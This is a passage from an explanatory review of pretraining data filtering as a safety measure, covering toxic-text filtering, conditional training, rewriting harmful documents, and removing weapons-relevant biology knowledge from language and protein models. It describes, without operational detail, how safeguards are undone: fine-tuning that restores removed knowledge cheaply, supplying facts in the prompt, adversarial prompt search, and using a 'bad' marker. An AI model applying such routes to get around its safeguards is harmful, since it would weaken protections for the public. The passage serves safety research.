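| 10% 4chan, weak shift | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium shift | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
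| 10% 4chan, strong shift | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

*Figures from Li and colleagues; lower is better throughout. Prediction error is the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text.*

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it. When both were given a weak shift, the 4chan model was less toxic, and its predictions barely worsened. The strong shift worsened its predictions much more, raising its error from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with a rise from 2.60 to 2.88 for the model trained without 4chan.

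Comparing the two models at about the same error is fairer. At an error of roughly 2.85, the model trained with 4chan text did better on Toxigen than the model trained without it (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit is therefore clearest for mild corrections.

Before any correction, adding toxic text had little effect on general ability. With the same total amount of training, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam on which guessing scores 25%, was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.1% when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. The average score on eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%.

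The benefit also depended on the post-training method. With direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a 10% share of toxic text lowered toxicity on Toxigen from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the same share lowered toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. They tested one small model and added one extreme source to a corpus that was already fairly clean, which is different from leaving the ordinary web unfiltered. If a company released such a model for download, users could also remove the correction and be left with the more toxic version.

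### Labelling toxic text

A developer can also keep toxic text and label it. In conditional training, a classifier scores each sentence of the training data, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence based on its score. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence. When people use the model, the developer supplies the "good" marker so that the model produces text like the sentences marked "good" in training.

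Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared this with filtering, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Their filter dropped whole documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest, so the filtered model trained on the same number of tokens as the others but with less variety in the text.

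Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, and after fine-tuning it scored close to the ordinary model on a set of language-understanding tasks.

Korbak and colleagues write in their introduction, citing earlier work, that removing all undesirable content "severely handicaps" a model, but they found a milder effect when they filtered out toxic text. The filtered model was less accurate than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, but filtering ranked second among the five methods they tried on language-understanding tasks. Filtering reduced ability much more when they used it to remove personal information or badly formatted code, although the model trained on filtered code did better than the one trained with conditional training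 on a test of writing working programs.

When Korbak and colleagues trained a model normally and added the markers only for the last half or last tenth of the data, its output was more toxic than that of a model trained with markers throughout. This supports addressing toxic text during pretraining, even if developers don't delete it.

A model trained with the markers can still write toxic text. Korbak and colleagues used another model to search for prompts that would provoke offensive replies, and it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds. The conditional model was still far more robust to such prompts than the ordinary one. Anyone who can run the model could presumably also supply the "bad" marker.

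Some evidence from a larger model supports this method. Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results for toxicity with PaLM 2 by adding markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and labelling to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and first trained a model only on documents that scored 0. They then added other kinds of text step by step.

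A language model rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 to explain the subject and its risks. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. For documents scoring 4 or 5, a model wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. Another set of documents presents these refusals as educational articles, which the paper calls moral education.

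After pretraining, every model received ordinary safety training, which brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training, so Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them again.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
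| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals and moral education also added | 20.0% | 42.9% |

*Figures from Maini and colleagues, whose "unfiltered" text came partly from collections that others had already cleaned.*

Strict filtering on its own made the model slightly less safe on this test. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never trained on unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. That fits Longpre and colleagues' finding about recognising toxicity, but a five-point gap between two models is modest evidence.

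Filtering barely reduced the model's abilities. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 35.2% to 34.6%. Adding the rewritten documents, which should have restored lost facts, lowered it further to 33.0%. Rewriting can also lose details. For example, the part of the lynching dialogue printed in the paper omits both Duluth and 1920. The rewritten text raised the overall average slightly, perhaps because a capable model wrote it.

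As a last step, Maini and colleagues inserted warning tags at random points in harmful documents, making up 5% of the documents' length. While the finished model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. With tags, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only in later fine-tuning. The paper gives no ability scores for the tagged model, so its claim of no loss of ability is based on the models without tags.

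A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), started these measures at different points in a 600-billion-token training run. Starting earlier caused no obvious loss of ability and seemed to go with slightly higher scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also adds synthetic text instead of filtering and reports only a marginal effect on general ability, but it studies how AI systems behave, so it provides little evidence about toxic language.

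Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite toxic passages in a way that stays closer to the originals. They use a language model to rephrase each passage. At every word, their method compares the model's predictions with those of a small model trained on hate speech, and lowers the probability of words to which the small model gives a high probability. It then picks the version that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning.

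The rewritten text was tested by fine-tuning four existing models on it. For GPT2-XL, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 54% to 18%, while the best earlier method lowered it to 42%. For LLaMA2-7B, the share fell from 59% to 16%.

Fine-tuning on the rewritten passages lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 40.9% to 38.6% and Falcon-7B's from 39.3% to 35.1%. The models' output also became less varied and less fluent by automatic measures. Shao and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the rewritten passages and to grade the models, which may make the method look more effective than it is. They present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it by fine-tuning finished models on rewritten hate speech, not by pretraining new ones on a cleaned corpus.

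In their experiments on toxic and harmful text, Longpre, Li, Korbak, Maini and their colleagues pretrained models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use. The effects of filtering may change with model size. When Longpre and colleagues studied the age of training data, out-of-date text clearly harmed their 1.5-billion-parameter models but had little consistent effect on their 20-million-parameter models. Their toxicity results come only from the larger size, so they don't show whether filtering harms capabilities more or less as models get bigger.

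## Removing dangerous technical knowledge

Filters for toxic text are meant to change how a model behaves. Some safety researchers instead use filtering to keep a model from learning facts that could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. They want the model to be worse at that subject, so they need to measure whether filtering also makes it worse at related subjects, such as ordinary biology.

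Developers who filter out dangerous technical knowledge accept some loss of capability because post-training usually leaves that knowledge in the model, and once a company publishes the weights (the model's parameters), anyone who downloads them can train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid earlier safeguards. The company can't recall the copies. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it, which should be harder. OpenAI defended its image filters with much the same argument.

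### Filtering biology out of a language model

*Deep Ignorance* was a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest models in the toxicity experiments.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms taken from scientific papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, and more than 90% of documents pass this way. A classifier then determines which of the rest to remove. Because the word search takes little computation and clears most documents, building and running the filter added only 0.83% to the computation used for training.

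The team also tried a stricter filter that skips the classifier and removes every document the word search flags. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. In a test set, over a third of the documents dealt with the sensitive topics. The word search found 98% of these, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share would be lower on the open web, where such documents are much rarer.

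O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

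| Filter | Sensitive biology | Sensitive biology, harder version | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, with classifier added in the final part | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word search and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

*Figures from O'Brien and colleagues. Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests.*

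The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version and kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the easier one. Their general ability did not suffer much. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, and the average of the other three barely changed. The word search alone lowered the score on MMLU, the broad exam, from 44.9% to 43.2%, while adding the classifier in the final part kept it at 44.8%. In that version, the team also replaced some of the removed documents with biology texts that the classifier had approved, which may have helped.

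These results look better than those of Maini and colleagues, whose strictly filtered model was slightly less safe than an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. A model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, so removing examples of such behaviour may not stop it. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small number of documents. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the evidence from both kinds of experiment.

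### The effect on neighbouring subjects

Anthropic reached a similar result with different methods. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that it could be removed. Searching for a list of dangerous names took the least compute, and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, judge each document against written rules took the most.

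On artificial test documents, the large model had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1). A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Chen and colleagues used the small model because the large one was too expensive to run on all the training data. They also tried having the large model check the small one's decisions, but models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the test of hazardous knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones, which is a reason to judge a filter by testing models trained on the filtered data.

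The chosen filter reduced accuracy on the hazardous test from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing scores 25% and the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing, so the experiment provides less evidence about how filtering affects models that would otherwise score well.

At this threshold, filtering did not significantly reduce performance in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code, prose or mathematics. At other thresholds, the mathematics scores rose and fell without a clear pattern. When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. The filtered and unfiltered training sets had the same number of documents, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from having less data.

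Both teams removed whole documents, while Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A news article about indoor farming may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

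Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show real dangerous abilities. They wanted to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either replaced them with a blank marker or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than removing whole documents did, though both reduced it somewhat.

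They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared the filters by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens replaced, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing that the filtered model had used. To match the largest model trained with document filtering, it would need about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models did about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no visible effect on their scores in other sciences or the humanities.

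Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its pretraining data. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, had found that filtering makes toxic text harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford think medical text is easier to recognise because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words, whereas an insult may consist entirely of familiar ones.

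The method depends on a good classifier. When the researchers added random errors to its labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text.

### How long the effect lasts

Unlike Chen and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training could restore what their filter had removed. They trained their models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models' scores rose, but these models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on unrelated, harmless text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly weakened the post-training safeguards.

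Co-author Stephen Casper overstated the result when he said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". In the 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues concede that they did not test a very large amount of training, and that anyone able to do a little could cheaply do more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good data. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make.

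Later evidence on durability is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a language model learns from words. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries.

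Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, and made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in them. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, and improved slightly on one test. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had more effect on larger models. Without filtering, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral mutations (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results). With a filter that removed all viral proteins but kept their non-viral relatives, the difference was only 0.071. For non-viral proteins, the two differences were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

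A single virus family accounted for about three quarters of the decline in predicting hidden parts of sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance but slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins. On the most demanding test, this training cost $47–79 in computing for the largest model and less for smaller ones. Scale AI and several academic partners had already reported that filtered knowledge may be recoverable from biological models.

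Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. This conflicts less than it seems to with the claim in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering is durable. That claim rests on a comparison with post-training safeguards, which fail almost at once, so a filter can last ten times as long and still be cheap to reverse. However, the estimate is based on the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, and O'Brien reports in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (O'Brien, 2026) that the filtered models still performed well below the unfiltered one after that training. Full recovery may therefore cost more.

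If the protein filter really was easier to reverse, there are several possible reasons, but no one has tested them. The protein models received more further training relative to their original training, about 0.4% compared with less than 0.1% in *Deep Ignorance*. They were also retrained on the same kind of sequence that the tests used, while the language models were trained on scientific papers and tested on exam questions. Protein data is also easy to get, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding data and note that other subjects may differ. If data is the real obstacle, a filter's durability depends on who can obtain the removed material, and the researchers suggest controlling access to it.

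It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to restore. In the protein study, recovery took a larger share of the original training as models grew, while Rathi and Radford found that it took a smaller share. This disagreement could be partly because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data.

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and found that the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding a post-training safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried.

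In 2025 the team played down this weakness, arguing that anyone who can search for the information could read it themselves. O'Brien has since changed his mind, because a model can help even someone who already has the facts. He writes that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments. He now worries that *Deep Ignorance* gave a "too rosy" picture, and thinks filtering alone is not enough for models with public weights.

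### The same knowledge in medicine and defence

A common objection is that doctors, vaccine researchers and security engineers need the same knowledge as attackers. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, the models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some of their answers were fluent but false, so a user might not notice that anything was missing.

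Researchers who favour filtering reply that a developer can make two models. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer could add the removed material later without retraining from scratch, and they expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. The protein study casts doubt on whether it would be expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model that can look things up in a restricted database, which would make the model's ability to use information in the prompt an advantage.

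Both proposals require the developer to control access. A company that publishes weights could still release a filtered model and offer the complete one only through its own service.

Another approach confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part before release, so a single training run produces versions with and without the knowledge. Anthropic is studying a method called GRAM to control access to such knowledge, but has not used it in any Claude model. The company warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate cleanly.

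### What developers say they filter

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training data and the exercises it used in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, while trying to keep general programming skills intact.

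The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot also argues that models with public weights help organisations check their own software, so the filter may weaken defenders as well as attackers.

Other language-model developers disclose less. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None of them gives precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filter worked. "Harmful content" can also mean abuse or sexual material, so these statements don't show that the companies remove dangerous technical knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe their work at Anthropic as an experiment and don't say whether any released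 Claude model uses the filter.

Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a biological model that learns from genomes, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the developers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Most developers of biological models take no such precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of some kind in 95% of leading language models but in only 1.4% of other biological AI models.
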